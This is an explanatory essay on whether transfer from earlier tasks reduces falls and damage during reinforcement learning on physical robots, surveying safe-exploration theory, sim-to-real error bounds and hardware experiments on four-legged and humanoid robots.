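# Can transfer from earlier tasks shorten the dangerous early phase of reinforcement learning on physical robots?

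## Why the first trials are dangerous and what transfer is meant to do

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A designer supplies a way to score each attempt, and the machine shifts towards whatever scored well. Much of the method's success has come in games and simulated worlds, where a bad attempt wastes a little computing time. On a physical robot, a bad attempt can mean a fall, a worn gear or a collision, and the attempts are usually worst at the start, when the robot has learned nothing yet. One proposed remedy is transfer, in which the robot starts a new task with experience from earlier ones.

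### How a robot learns by trial and error

Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, explain the vocabulary with a robot arm that returns a table-tennis ball. The state is the information about the present moment needed to predict the next, which here means the positions and velocities of the ball and of the robot's joints. An action is a command to the motors, such as a torque. The reward is a number the robot receives at each step, which might depend on whether the ball clears the net and how much energy the stroke used. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learning means changing them. A trial is one run of the task from start to finish. Its return is the sum of its rewards, and the goal of learning is to find the policy with the highest average return.

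The simplest way to improve a policy is to perturb it and compare results. Run the current parameters, θ, and note the return. Add a small random change to θ, run the task again, and note how far the return rose or fell. After enough such changes, a linear regression of the differences in return on the differences in parameters gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the return climbs fastest. The learner then takes a small step that way:

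θ(new) = θ(old) + α × estimated gradient

where α sets the size of the step. Kober and colleagues describe this "finite difference" method as straightforward but noisy and inefficient, since every step needs at least as many perturbed policies as there are parameters. The trials add up quickly. Isele (2018), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning On Mobile Robots*, a doctoral dissertation, used 11 trials per step and 30 steps for each wheeled robot that learned from scratch, which makes 330 trials per robot. Many other algorithms perturb the actions instead of the parameters, by adding random noise to the motor commands. Either way the robot learns by doing things whose outcome it cannot yet predict.

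### Why the early trials carry the most risk

A learner that starts from scratch normally has random parameters, so its policy may do anything the motors allow. Some algorithms initially choose actions at random instead of using the policy. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged robot for learning experiments and trained it with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm. The standard code they adapted takes 5,000 random steps before learning begins, which amounts to ten minutes at this robot's step length of 0.12 seconds. The team cut this to 2,000 steps, about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot, and found that performance hardly changed.

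Random commands also strain a robot's hardware. Engineers usually draw fresh noise at every time step, so the command to a joint can reverse within a fraction of a second. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the resulting jerky motion can damage motors and increase wear. The paper describes the problem on three real robots and concludes that one of them, which moves by tendons, could not use this kind of noise at all. It adds that the jerkiness is less noticeable in simulation, where most of the field was working. Filtering the commands or drawing noise that changes slowly helps, but neither gives the learner information about which movements to avoid.

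A robot with no prior knowledge has to fall to learn that leaning too far makes it fall. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defines exploration as taking actions that don't seem best given current information but help the agent learn about its environment. It notes that common exploration rules are not designed to avoid dangerous situations. One of its examples is a robot helicopter that runs into the ground.

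*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) lists repeated falls, self-collisions, jerky actuation and collisions with obstacles, any of which may damage the robot or its surroundings. The Open Ant was built to survive exploration, with motors large for its size and joints that cannot strike each other. Its developers still recorded abraded feet, cracked leg housings, worn plastic gears and a leg that broke during an experiment and took ten minutes to repair. Falls are riskier for a humanoid, whose head and torso house fragile and expensive devices. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives those parts special protection and also aims to limit damage to joints and actuators. In that paper's simulations, a robot rewarded for bracing with its arms learned to push them straight against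 the ground, which would probably break them on a real machine.

A person has to stand close to the robot, and sometimes reach in, during the period when it is least predictable. Kober and colleagues mention the person who puts the pole back on the robot's hand each time a pole-balancing trial fails, and Isele notes that running random trajectories on physical robots required a human presence. Standard benchmarks leave this out. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that benchmarks typically return the robot to its starting position every 100 to 1,000 steps without counting the effort of intervening. These resets also hide situations that the robot cannot undo for itself, such as an object pushed out of the arm's reach.

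### What transfer is meant to do

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) defines transfer as using experience from one or more source tasks on a target task. Transfer can also hurt performance, because behavior that suited the source task may be wrong for the target. When a learner does worse with the earlier experience than it would have done without it, this is called negative transfer.

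Three forms of transfer matter most here, and they differ in how much the robot must act on the target task before it has a usable policy. Zero-shot policy prediction requires no trials. The learner computes a policy from a description of the new task, such as the mass and length of a pole to be balanced. One-shot learning allows the policy a single update. It usually relies on meta-learning, which trains the learner on many tasks to find parameters that one update can adapt to a new task. The robot must still collect data for that update by acting on the new task with an unadapted policy. Fine-tuning continues training an old policy on the new task for as long as necessary.

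The source task may be a simulated copy of the target, which is attractive because nothing breaks in a simulator. But simulators are imperfect, so the simulated and real robots respond differently to the same commands. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap. Kober and colleagues explain that small modelling errors accumulate until the two robots are doing different things. Policies often transfer well on tasks that tend to stabilise themselves, but they often perform poorly on pole balancing, where small deviations have drastic consequences. The gap can also mislead a designer choosing among policies. Lupu and colleagues moved ten policies from simulator to robot, and the one that performed best in simulation came sixth on the hardware.

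### The claim under examination

Isele's dissertation on robots that learn many tasks in succession includes a table comparing methods. The safety entry for Isele's own method, which predicts a policy from a task description, reads "Zero-shot learning skips over the earliest (most dangerous) part of learning." The entry for meta-learning is slightly weaker and reads "One-shot learning helps skip over earliest (most dangerous) part of learning." In the column for whether each method has been run on robots, both are marked "In simulation". The two methods that had been run on real robots are marked "No" for safety.

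An earlier method that Isele tested on real robots shares knowledge between tasks only after the robot has partly learned the new task from a random start, so the robot still goes through the dangerous early trials that transfer was meant to avoid. A predicted policy replaces the random start, and Isele describes such a policy as already near optimal "and therefore safer and more predictable".

The argument that transfer makes learning safer assumes that the danger lies mainly at the beginning and that a policy with a high return seldom fails. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither is true by definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an exploration strategy which coherently pursues a bad plan could do more harm than random actions, and a transferred policy does act coherently. Kober and colleagues consider it dangerous on real systems that algorithms based on estimates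 of future reward can change the policy abruptly during learning. Danger may also continue after learning ends. A gait that has converged may still be jerky or use too much energy, according to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned*, and a very hard table-tennis stroke may score well but shorten the life of the arm.

Isele acknowledges in the dissertation that learning methods rarely reach perfect accuracy without failing first, and that a self-driving car should never collide just to learn from the collision. For that case, Isele adds separate safety constraints rather than relying on transfer alone.

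### Three measures that come apart

Whether transfer shortens the dangerous phase depends on how it is measured. In their survey, Taylor and Stone list five common measures of transfer, two of which matter here. The jumpstart is the gain in performance on the target task before the learner has trained on it. The time to threshold is how long the learner takes to reach a preset level of performance, which on a robot is naturally counted in trials. Taylor and Stone acknowledge that the jumpstart does not measure anything that happens once learning begins, and that the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The other three measures are final performance, total reward, and a ratio of total rewards with and without transfer.

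None of the five counts failures. Total reward comes closest, but only if the designer has included a penalty for failing. The reward for the Open Ant, for example, is only the distance covered in the right direction. Even with a penalty, a lot of good walking can outweigh a few bad falls in the total. A third measure is therefore necessary, the failure count, which is the number of falls, collisions, limit violations or emergency stops during learning. It has to include failures that happen while the robot explores. Sharma and colleagues distinguish between scoring a learner's current best policy in separate test runs and scoring everything the robot does over its lifetime, and the test-run score leaves out falls during exploration.

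The measures can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. Three walking robots learn the same gait until each reaches the same set speed. One starts from scratch, and the other two, A and B, start with different kinds of transferred experience.

| Invented learner | Trials to reach the set speed | Falls on the way | Falls per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 200 | 45 | 22.5 |
| Transfer A | 100 | 40 | 40 |
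| Transfer B | 180 | 5 | 2.8 |

A needed half as many trials as the robot that learned from scratch, but it avoided only five of that robot's 45 falls and fell nearly twice as often per trial. B needed only a tenth fewer trials but avoided 40 of the falls, so an owner who pays for repairs would choose B. The jumpstart does not reliably show which robot is safer either. A might have inherited a fast gait from a lighter robot, one that covers a lot of ground before tipping over. If the reward is distance covered, A's first trial would score well even though it ended in a fall.

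In the same invented example, suppose the robot that learns from scratch has 30 of its 45 falls in the first 60 trials. "Skipping" those trials would mean learning as that robot does from trial 61 onward, which would take 140 trials and 15 falls. Neither A nor B does this. A learns the task faster but is still exposed to the danger, while B still has most of the learning to do and does it carefully.

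An evaluation of transfer must also decide whether to count the time and falls spent on the earlier task. Taylor and Stone observe that most studies leave out the time, which may be reasonable if the robot had to learn the earlier task anyway. If a robot fell 60 times on hardware while learning the earlier task, and that experience later saved it 40 falls, transfer was worthwhile only if the earlier task was worth learning for its own sake or if other robots can use the experience too. Falls in a simulator can be left out because they damage no hardware.

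Some kinds of evidence cover these measures better than others. A theorem can bound how far the first policy's expected return lies below the best possible, which concerns the jumpstart, but it covers failures only if they are part of the problem's formal definition. Simulated experiments can yield all three measures over as many runs as the statistics require, but a simulated fall breaks nothing, and the count of falls is only as accurate as the simulator's model of contact and friction. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which presents a method for reducing falls during training, has so far tested it only in simulation and states that it does not replace human supervision or emergency stops. Hardware trials record real falls and real wear, but usually in small numbers. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning on a Physical Robot* (Barrett, Taylor and Stone, 2010) used five runs per method on a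 humanoid, too few for statistical conclusions, and kept the robot seated to protect it, so there were no falls to count. Samples have since grown, and *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three kinds of robot. Records from working fleets can show how often robots fail in ordinary use, but they cannot show how many failures or trials transfer has saved unless the operator also lets some robots learn from scratch.

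## What theory can and cannot guarantee about a transferred policy

A guarantee about a robot's first trial on a new task can depend only on what the designer knows or assumes beforehand. Several theorems guarantee safe learning, but each requires such an assumption. It matters a great deal to the robot's owner whether anyone can check that assumption before the first real trial.

### Why a learner needs a safe starting point

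Suppose a robot must move left or right, and one of these movements will break it, but it has no information about which. Whatever rule it follows, it moves left with some probability p, so it breaks with probability p if left is the bad movement and 1 − p if right is. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so no rule can do better than a coin toss in both cases. With ten movements of which only one is safe, the same reasoning gives a worst-case failure probability of at least 90%. The robot can do better only if it knows something in advance, for example that standing still is harmless.

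Much of the older theory of exploration assumes ergodicity, which means that the robot can eventually get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that most physical systems would break before exploring much, and that a crashed helicopter cannot recover on its own. Their weaker requirement is that, whenever the experiment stops, the robot must still be able to return to its home state with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level. They calculate the probability of return from a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each way the world might work.

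Their main test simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could drive down steep slopes but not back up them, and its prior belief came from height measurements taken from orbit. A safety level of 100% was impossible. At 98%, the rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain as a rover that ignored safety, because the latter soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the average of its beliefs, ignoring their uncertainty, did as badly as the one that ignored safety.

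Another line of work starts from a policy known to be safe. The SafeOpt algorithm tries only settings that its statistical model predicts to be safe with high probability, and works outward from settings already known to be safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied a modified version to a real quadrotor drone, and needed the controller's structure and a set of safe initial parameters. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the guarantee to several safety constraints at once. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applied the idea to a rover exploring an unknown map, again starting from points known to be safe.

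Transfer can supply the safe policy, as Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a cautious policy trained in simulation or on recorded data as a fallback while the robot learns a better one. Before each action, SOOPER adds the safety cost the robot has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the action and then follows the fallback. If the total reaches a preset budget, the fallback takes over. The paper proves that, with high probability, every training episode satisfies the safety constraint. In five repetitions on a real race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the original policy and stayed within the constraint.

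The proof assumes that the fallback is already safe on the real robot. It also assumes known limits on how abruptly the robot's behavior can change from one state to the next. The constraint applies to expected cost, so an individual episode can still end in a collision. Wendl and colleagues list constraints on particular states as future work.

Flying the quadrotor with its initial parameters cannot verify that they are safe before the first trial, because that flight is already a real trial. An engineer may have good reasons to trust a cautious controller, such as a physical model or years of use on similar machines. SafeOpt and SOOPER extend that trust to new policies, but they cannot establish that the starting policy is safe.

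Earlier tasks may supply the missing knowledge. In *Regret bounds for meta Bayesian optimization with an unknown Gaussian process prior*, Wang, Kim and Kaelbling (2018) estimate a prior from earlier data instead of asking the designer for one, and prove that the resulting choices come close to the best possible. Their theorem is about performance, and it requires the earlier data to come from the same prior as the new task. *MESA* (2021) proposes learning about danger from records of earlier robots' accidents. Both ideas are reasonable, but instead of assuming that the starting policy is safe, they assume that the new task resembles the old ones.

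### How a modelling error becomes a failure probability

When the earlier experience comes from a simulator, we can calculate how closely the simulator must match the robot. Suppose both start in the same state and receive the same command. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probability that an event, such as a foot slipping, happens in the next step in the simulator and the probability that it happens on the robot. Let e be the largest such distance across all states and commands.

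Now imagine running the simulator and the robot side by side with the same policy and the same starting state. Their next-step probabilities differ by at most e, so it is possible to pair up their random outcomes in such a way that both reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. If they do, the policy gives both the same command, and the argument repeats. The chance that they separate at any given step is at most e, so the chance that they separate at some point in T steps is at most T × e. A run that fails on one system and succeeds on the other must have separated somewhere. Therefore:

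|P(failure on robot) − P(failure in simulator)| ≤ T × e

With T = 250 steps and e = 0.0001, the two failure probabilities differ by at most 0.025, so a policy that falls in 1% of simulated trials would fall in at most 3.5% of real ones. With T = 1,000 and e = 0.001, the bound is 1, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The sharper formula 1 − (1 − e)^T gives 0.63, which is little better. The race car in the SOOPER experiment received 60 commands a second, so it would reach 1,000 steps in only about 17 seconds.

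A policy can be safe even when the bound is large, because many modelling errors are harmless and feedback corrects others. But the bound is very hard to make small, because total variation can be large even when the simulator is only slightly wrong. Suppose the robot's next position along one axis has random noise with a standard deviation of one millimetre, and the simulator has the same noise but a slightly wrong average. To keep e below 0.0001, the error in the average must stay below about a quarter of a micrometre. If neither system has noise, any difference in position makes e equal to 1.

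As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, avoid this problem by using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the two systems' outcomes are, so a small error in position counts as small. They prove a bound of the form:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL / (1 − γ)] × average mismatch

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which gives later costs less weight. L is the most that the real robot's expected future cost can change per unit of change in its state. The fraction γ / (1 − γ), which equals 99 at γ = 0.99, replaces T. L is likely to be large for a walking robot close to tipping over, because a difference of one centimetre can determine whether it falls.

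As and colleagues acknowledge that L and the mismatch are both unknown before the first trial, and that estimating them takes data from the real system. Their practical method runs many simulators with different physical settings and treats differences between their predictions as a sign of mismatch. Training then penalises the policy for entering states where the predictions differ. This works best when the real robot is similar to the simulated ones. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, such as slack in a gear, their predictions can match and still be wrong.

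With this method, a race car and a four-legged robot both stayed within their cost budgets on hardware. The comparison policies came from plain domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training but adds no penalty for disagreement. They met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on the real machines. Low simulated cost therefore predicted safety on hardware poorly, even after training on varied physics.

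### What an average over many tasks leaves open

A robot that learns many tasks in succession might do well overall even if no one can guarantee its behavior on any particular task. *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) proves a guarantee about overall performance. Its learner builds the policy for each task from a shared set of components, mixed in proportions specific to the task. In each round it receives a task, possibly one it has seen before, and updates both the components and the proportions.

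The theorem bounds the learner's regret, which is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed choice of components and proportions, picked with hindsight. After R rounds, the regret is at most a constant times √R, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The result holds for any order of tasks, even one chosen by an adversary. The proof assumes policies with normally distributed actions and replaces each task's true loss with a linear approximation.

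Suppose, for example, that the constant is 1 and each crash adds 1 to the loss. The bound then allows a total regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds, an average of only 0.01 per round. If those rounds include 100 different tasks, the robot could crash the first time it tries each one and still satisfy the bound.

The method handles safety separately, through linear limits on the policy's parameters for each task, written Aα ≤ b, where α is the list of parameters. After each update, the algorithm moves the parameters back inside these limits. A policy counts as "safe" if α lies in the permitted region, which anyone can check by arithmetic before the robot moves. But this protects the robot only if every policy in the region is harmless, and the theorem takes the region as given. In the experiments, the authors chose the regions themselves.

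Those experiments used simulated masses on springs, poles balanced on carts, and quadrotors. On the quadrotor, the method needed one observation of a task to find parameters within the limits, while two methods that ignored the limits needed 510 and 545. Each observation consisted of 50 runs of 150 steps, so a real quadrotor could fly many runs before the method found safe parameters. The quadrotor also started from a standard controller rather than random parameters, so the safe starting point again came from outside the theorem.

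A starting policy chosen for its average performance can still be dangerous on an individual robot. Abel, Jinnai and colleagues (2018), in *Policy and Value Transfer in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, identify the initial policy with the best expected performance over a distribution of tasks. That policy could work well on 99 robots out of 100 and wreck the other one, if the gains on the 99 outweigh the loss.

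### Training with disturbances

A designer who cannot measure the difference between source and target can try to train a policy that tolerates many differences. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) first train such a policy, called the guide, in a simulator. The guide has no task to complete, but it earns a bonus for moving around and must keep its safety cost below a limit. During training, they disturb its actions with random noise or with an opponent that acts to raise the cost, or they reward the guide for acting more randomly. The disturbances stand in for changes in mass or friction that the guide might encounter later.

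The guide then supervises a second policy, the student, on the target task. The student acts until the robot incurs a safety cost, and from then on the guide controls the robot. This suits costs that build up gradually, such as time spent inside a hazard zone, but the guide takes over too late if the first cost is a fall that breaks the robot.

Their theorem assumes that the source and target have the same actions, that target states can be translated into source states without losing information relevant to safety, and that the possible target dynamics (the ways the target might respond to commands) differ from one another by no more than some finite amount. Under these assumptions, there is a distance δ such that if the guide is safe under all dynamics within δ of the source, it is also safe under every possible target dynamics.

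The proof sets δ to the distance from the source to the farthest possible target. A guide that is safe everywhere within that distance is then safe on the target, because the target lies within it. The third assumption is easy to satisfy, and it always holds if the distance is total variation, which never exceeds 1. The difficulty is the size of δ, which the designer cannot calculate without knowing how different the target might be. According to the paper, theory connects the amount of noise in training to the size of δ only in specific cases, and there may be no useful safe policy if δ is too large. A policy of doing nothing is often safe everywhere, but the student can't learn from it.

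Zubia and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated robot that had to avoid obstacles. They tried 64 combinations of mass and friction, varying each from half to one and a half times its original value. The table gives the highest expected cost across these combinations for guides trained without noise and with one level of random noise.

| Simulated environment | Cost limit | Worst cost, no noise | Worst cost, noise weight 0.29 |
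|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 5 | 805.1 | 3.2 |
| Five hazards that change place | 8 | 862.6 | 95.7 |
| Eight hazards and eight movable vases | 25 | 536.9 | 859.0 |

Training with noise made the guide safe in the first environment. In the second, it cut the worst cost by nearly 90% but left it far above the limit, and in the third it made the guide worse. The researchers trained only one batch of guides and warn against drawing conclusions about which noise level is best. The student's results also varied. In the second environment, with a heavy robot and little friction, a guide trained with noise kept the student safe almost from the first episode. But another guide that looked robust on its own gave its student a very poor start under the worst dynamics.

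These tests could cover every combination because the researchers had chosen the range of masses and frictions. Before a real robot's first trial, an engineer can weigh it and perhaps measure the floor's friction, but no one can list every other way the robot might differ from the simulator.

### When the old and new tasks conflict

Suppose a delivery robot has trained with low, heavy loads, and braking hard kept it from hitting walls. Its next load is either another low one or a tall one that topples under hard braking, and the robot cannot tell which from its records or its task description. It must therefore behave the same way in both cases, but braking hard would topple the tall load and braking gently would send the robot into the wall with the low one. This is the same choice between two movements as before, and the robot's experience does not help because it fits both possibilities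 equally well.

Experience can even make a robot fail more often, which is a form of negative transfer. A robot that chose its braking at random would topple the tall load about half the time, while the experienced robot, whose earlier tasks gave it good reason to brake hard, would topple it nearly every time.

None of the theorems rules this out, because the tall load either breaks an assumption of each theorem or falls outside its guarantee. A rover-style belief built from low loads would give the tall load a tiny probability, so the calculated safety level would be high. SOOPER's fallback would itself brake hard and cause the accident. In the T × e bound, e would be close to 1 during braking. The lifelong learner could correct its policy only after the first round, when the load would already be on the floor. The disturbance method would need a δ large enough to include tall loads, and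 the only policy safe for both low and tall loads might be to move very slowly or not at all.

A task description can resolve the conflict only if it includes the feature that matters. A description that lists the load's weight but not its height would give the robot the same policy for both loads.

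## Trials on physical robots, from scratch and with earlier tasks

The benefit of transfer depends on how many trials and failures a robot would go through without it. For some robots that number is already small. Several four-legged robots have learned to walk from random parameters in an hour or less. If such a robot would fall 15 times without transfer, transfer can prevent at most those 15 falls.

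### Learning to walk from nothing

In 2022, two groups at the University of California, Berkeley, each trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, directly on hardware. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) taught theirs to walk in about 20 minutes. Earlier projects had needed one and a half to two hours with the Minitaur, a simpler robot with two motors per leg. The A1 spent its first minute taking actions drawn uniformly at random. It then updated its policy after every action, 20 times a second. After five minutes it inched forward unsteadily, and after ten it took large steps but could not keep its balance. By 15 minutes it had settled on a more cautious gait. All four runs on foam tiles succeeded, and the robot also learned on a soft mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail.

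In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) gave the A1 a harder task by starting it on its back. Their learner builds a world model, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions, and improves its policy on predicted movements instead of real ones, so many bad attempts never reach the motors. The robot rolled off its back within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after an hour. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that the Open Ant's developers used, learned only to roll over in that time, and the experimenters had to free the robot's legs from a locked position. Once the DayDreamer robot had trained for an hour, the experimenters began knocking it over with a pole as it walked. Ten minutes later it could withstand light pushes and quickly roll back onto its feet after hard ones. Nobody has to pick up a robot with that skill, although falls still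 wear it out.

Robots seem to learn to walk unusually quickly. With the same algorithm, a robot arm took eight hours to learn to move balls between two bins at 2.5 balls a minute, and it improved little in the first two hours.

Both groups took precautions. Smith and colleagues confined each joint to a narrow range around a standing pose, and changed that pose after finding in early runs on the hardware that another one led to fewer failures. In their simulated tests, a robot without the narrow range made no progress. The real robot wore a protective shell, and a trial ended when its body tilted by more than 30 degrees. The robot then stood up using a policy trained in an earlier project, so even the training "from scratch" used one transferred skill. Wu and colleagues filtered out rapid changes in the motor commands and moved the robot by hand when it reached the edge of the training area.

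Smith and colleagues also found that their first reward favored falling. It measured speed in the direction the robot faced, which is high when the robot tips forward, so the robot dived onto its head. They fixed this by measuring speed along the ground.

Neither group reported a total number of falls. *Gait in Eight* (Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues, 2025) did count falls, on a 12-kilogram four-legged robot called HoneyBadger. Learning to walk forward took 20,000 time steps, or a little over eight minutes of motion. The sessions lasted much longer because people had to stand the robot up after falls and turn it round at the edge of the area. Safety triggers also interrupted training, for example when a joint came close to its limit.

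The team compared two kinds of control. In the first, the policy chooses the joint angles directly. In the second, a built-in rhythm makes the robot step in place, and the policy adjusts where the feet go. All but one of the runs below used CrossQ, a newer algorithm related to soft actor-critic.

| Task | Control | Falls | Session length | Speed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, office | Joint angles, with soft actor-critic | 43 | 40 min | 0.013 m/s |
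| Forward, office | Joint angles | 15 | 25 min | 0.85 m/s |
| Forward, office | Built-in rhythm | 38 | 30 min | 0.3 m/s |
| Forward, cobblestones | Joint angles | 19 | 19 min | 0.25 m/s |
| Forward, cobblestones | Built-in rhythm | 39 | 17 min | 0.33 m/s |
| Any direction, cobblestones | Joint angles | 6 | 25 min | Stood still |
| Any direction, cobblestones | Built-in rhythm | 43 | 33 min | 0.25 m/s forward, 0.15 m/s sideways |

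The robot with the fewest falls learned nothing useful. It fell rarely because it could not master walking in every direction and stood instead, so a failure count means little without a measure of performance. On the cobblestones, the shorter of the two forward sessions had twice as many falls as the longer one.

The simulation results were also wrong about which kind of control was safer. In simulation, the built-in rhythm caused no falls and joint-angle control caused several. On the real robot, the rhythm repeatedly set off the joint-limit trigger, causing what Bohlinger and colleagues call "many unnecessary falls".

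### The case for accepting the early phase

A laboratory with a small, sturdy robot, a padded floor and someone free for half an hour could reasonably conclude from these numbers that it doesn't need transfer. Learning on the robot avoids the sim-to-real gap, and there is no earlier experience to mislead the learner. The policy also fits the individual machine, including its worn gears and ageing battery. Building a simulator or training on source tasks takes time, and for a single skill that could easily be a greater burden than 15 falls.

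This case weakens as the number of skills grows. A robot that fell 15 to 40 times while learning each of ten skills would fall 150 to 400 times in total.

Learning from scratch also depends on knowledge the designers have built in. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) notes that efficient training on physical robots typically relies on strong assumptions from control theory, which keep the robot stable while it explores. In one of its examples, a two-legged robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes, but only because it already had a stable backup controller. Smith and colleagues used simulated tests to help choose their joint ranges and learning algorithm. None of this is transfer in the sense of a policy learned on another task, but it serves some of the same purposes. A narrow range of joint angles rules out many dangerous movements before the first trial, and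 an engineer can check the range without moving the robot.

### Robots that must keep their balance

Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, argue that 20-minute learning depends on a restricted range of actions and a statically stable robot, such as a four-legged one that stays upright if it freezes in a normal stance. They therefore argue that it does not extend to two-legged robots that must keep correcting themselves in mid-step to avoid falling.

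Simulated results from November 2026 suggest that they are right about the danger, though perhaps not about the time. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, from scratch in simulation, using one simulated robot at a time to stay close to learning on hardware. Both learned to walk after about 13 minutes of motion, comparable to the four-legged robots. But the G1 fell 443 times on average and the T1 437 times, or about once every two seconds. The real HoneyBadger, in its best office session, fell about once every 33 seconds of motion. If a person needed 30 seconds to stand a humanoid up again, 440 falls would mean more than three and a half hours of lifting, plus any repairs.

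In the runs in which the robot learned to walk, 99% of the falls happened before it could do so. This is good evidence for one of the assumptions behind transfer, that most of the danger comes before the robot is competent. The dangerous phase lasted as long as the robot was still learning to walk, rather than ending after a few trials.

Faster learning is also safer if the robot keeps falling at about the same rate. In the same experiments, Bohlinger and Peters tried several versions of their method, and in those where every run succeeded, the robots fell between 28 and 40 times per minute until they could walk. With the rate so steady, halving the learning time roughly halves the number of falls. A transferred policy could raise or lower the rate by making the robot move less or more cautiously while it learns.

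Most of the improvement came from two engineering changes that involved no earlier task. The first made the joints stiffer, so they followed commands more closely. The second used the robot's symmetry to treat each recorded step with the left leg as a step with the right leg too. Together they cut the average number of falls from over 2,000 to about 440. The simulated motion sensor had no noise or bias, and Bohlinger and Peters expect a real robot's sensor errors to accumulate.

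Researchers usually hold a real humanoid up while it learns. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, hung a 56-centimetre, 3.4-kilogram humanoid from a robot arm by four elastic ropes. In one experiment, it learned from scratch within 15 minutes to swing itself back and forth by moving its legs. The arm detected failures and reset the robot with little human help. But the robot cannot fall while swinging from ropes, and for walking, the team started from a policy trained in simulation. Their arm can lift only five kilograms, so they propose an industrial arm or a crane for full-sized robots.

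Hu and colleagues note that methods for adapting a policy on real four-legged robots implicitly rely on those robots' stability, whereas any initial shortfall in a humanoid's performance risks a fall. This makes transfer both more valuable and more demanding for humanoids. A slightly wrong walking policy may leave a four-legged robot limping while it learns to correct the error, but the same policy could make a humanoid fall in its first few steps, even if it was much better than a random one.

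### Building on a simpler task

Transfer between two tasks on the same physical robot dates back at least to 2010, when Barrett and colleagues taught a seated Nao humanoid to hit a ball with its right hand. The robot had to send the ball as far as possible at an angle of 45 degrees. Every 75 milliseconds, it could change the speed of one joint or none. In the source task, only the two shoulder joints moved, which gave five possible actions. The target task added two elbow joints, which raised the number to nine.

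Their method reuses a critic, the learned estimate of how much future reward an action will bring. For each situation s and action a in the target task, the robot adds two estimates:

Q(s, a) = Q_source(s′, a′) + Q_target(s, a)

Here s′ and a′ are the matching situation and action in the source task, which the researchers specified by hand. The first estimate stays fixed, and the second learns to correct its errors. The elbow movements had no match in the source task, so the researchers gave them the average value of the source actions.

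Each run lasted 50 attempts, or about half an hour. The robots with transfer earned more reward over the whole test, even when the researchers counted the 50 source attempts against them. In the first few attempts, the robots without transfer appeared to do better. Barrett and colleagues attribute this to a few outliers, but the trials still show no jumpstart from one real task to the next. A larger experiment in simulation, with 50 runs of 1,000 attempts per method, confirmed the gain in final reward at a confidence level of 99%.

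Practising the full task in simulation first gave the biggest early gain on the real robot. The simulator did not model collisions between parts of the robot's body, so the policy with the best start had no training on collisions between the arm and torso. Barrett and colleagues do not report any such collision.

### Building policies from shared components

Isele's experiments with wheeled robots used many source tasks instead of one. Their method, the Policy Gradient Efficient Lifelong Learning Algorithm, or PG-ELLA, mixes each policy from shared components, as the lifelong learner of Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton does:

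θ = L s

θ is the list of policy parameters for one task. L is a table whose columns are the shared components, and s lists how much of each component the task uses. The method prefers a sparse s, meaning that most of its entries are zero, so each policy draws on only a few components.

When a new task arrives, PG-ELLA works as follows:

1. The robot practises the new task on its own for a while. This produces a rough policy, α.
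2. The algorithm looks for the mixture closest to α. It chooses s to minimise the squared distance between α and L s, plus a penalty on the size of the entries in s. The full method gives more weight to errors in parameters that strongly affect the return.
3. It adjusts the components in L so that they fit the new task as well as the old ones.
4. It replaces the rough policy with L s. The policies for the old tasks change too, because they use the same components.

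In an invented example, a policy has three parameters and is built from two components, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Practice on the new task has produced the rough policy (0.3, 1.9, 3.1). Without the penalty, the closest mixture is 0.5 times the first component plus 2 times the second, which gives (0.5, 2, 3). If the components capture what good policies have in common, the small difference between the two policies is mostly error from too little practice, and replacing the rough policy with the mixture removes it. But the replacement loses useful information if the new task needs something that neither component contains.

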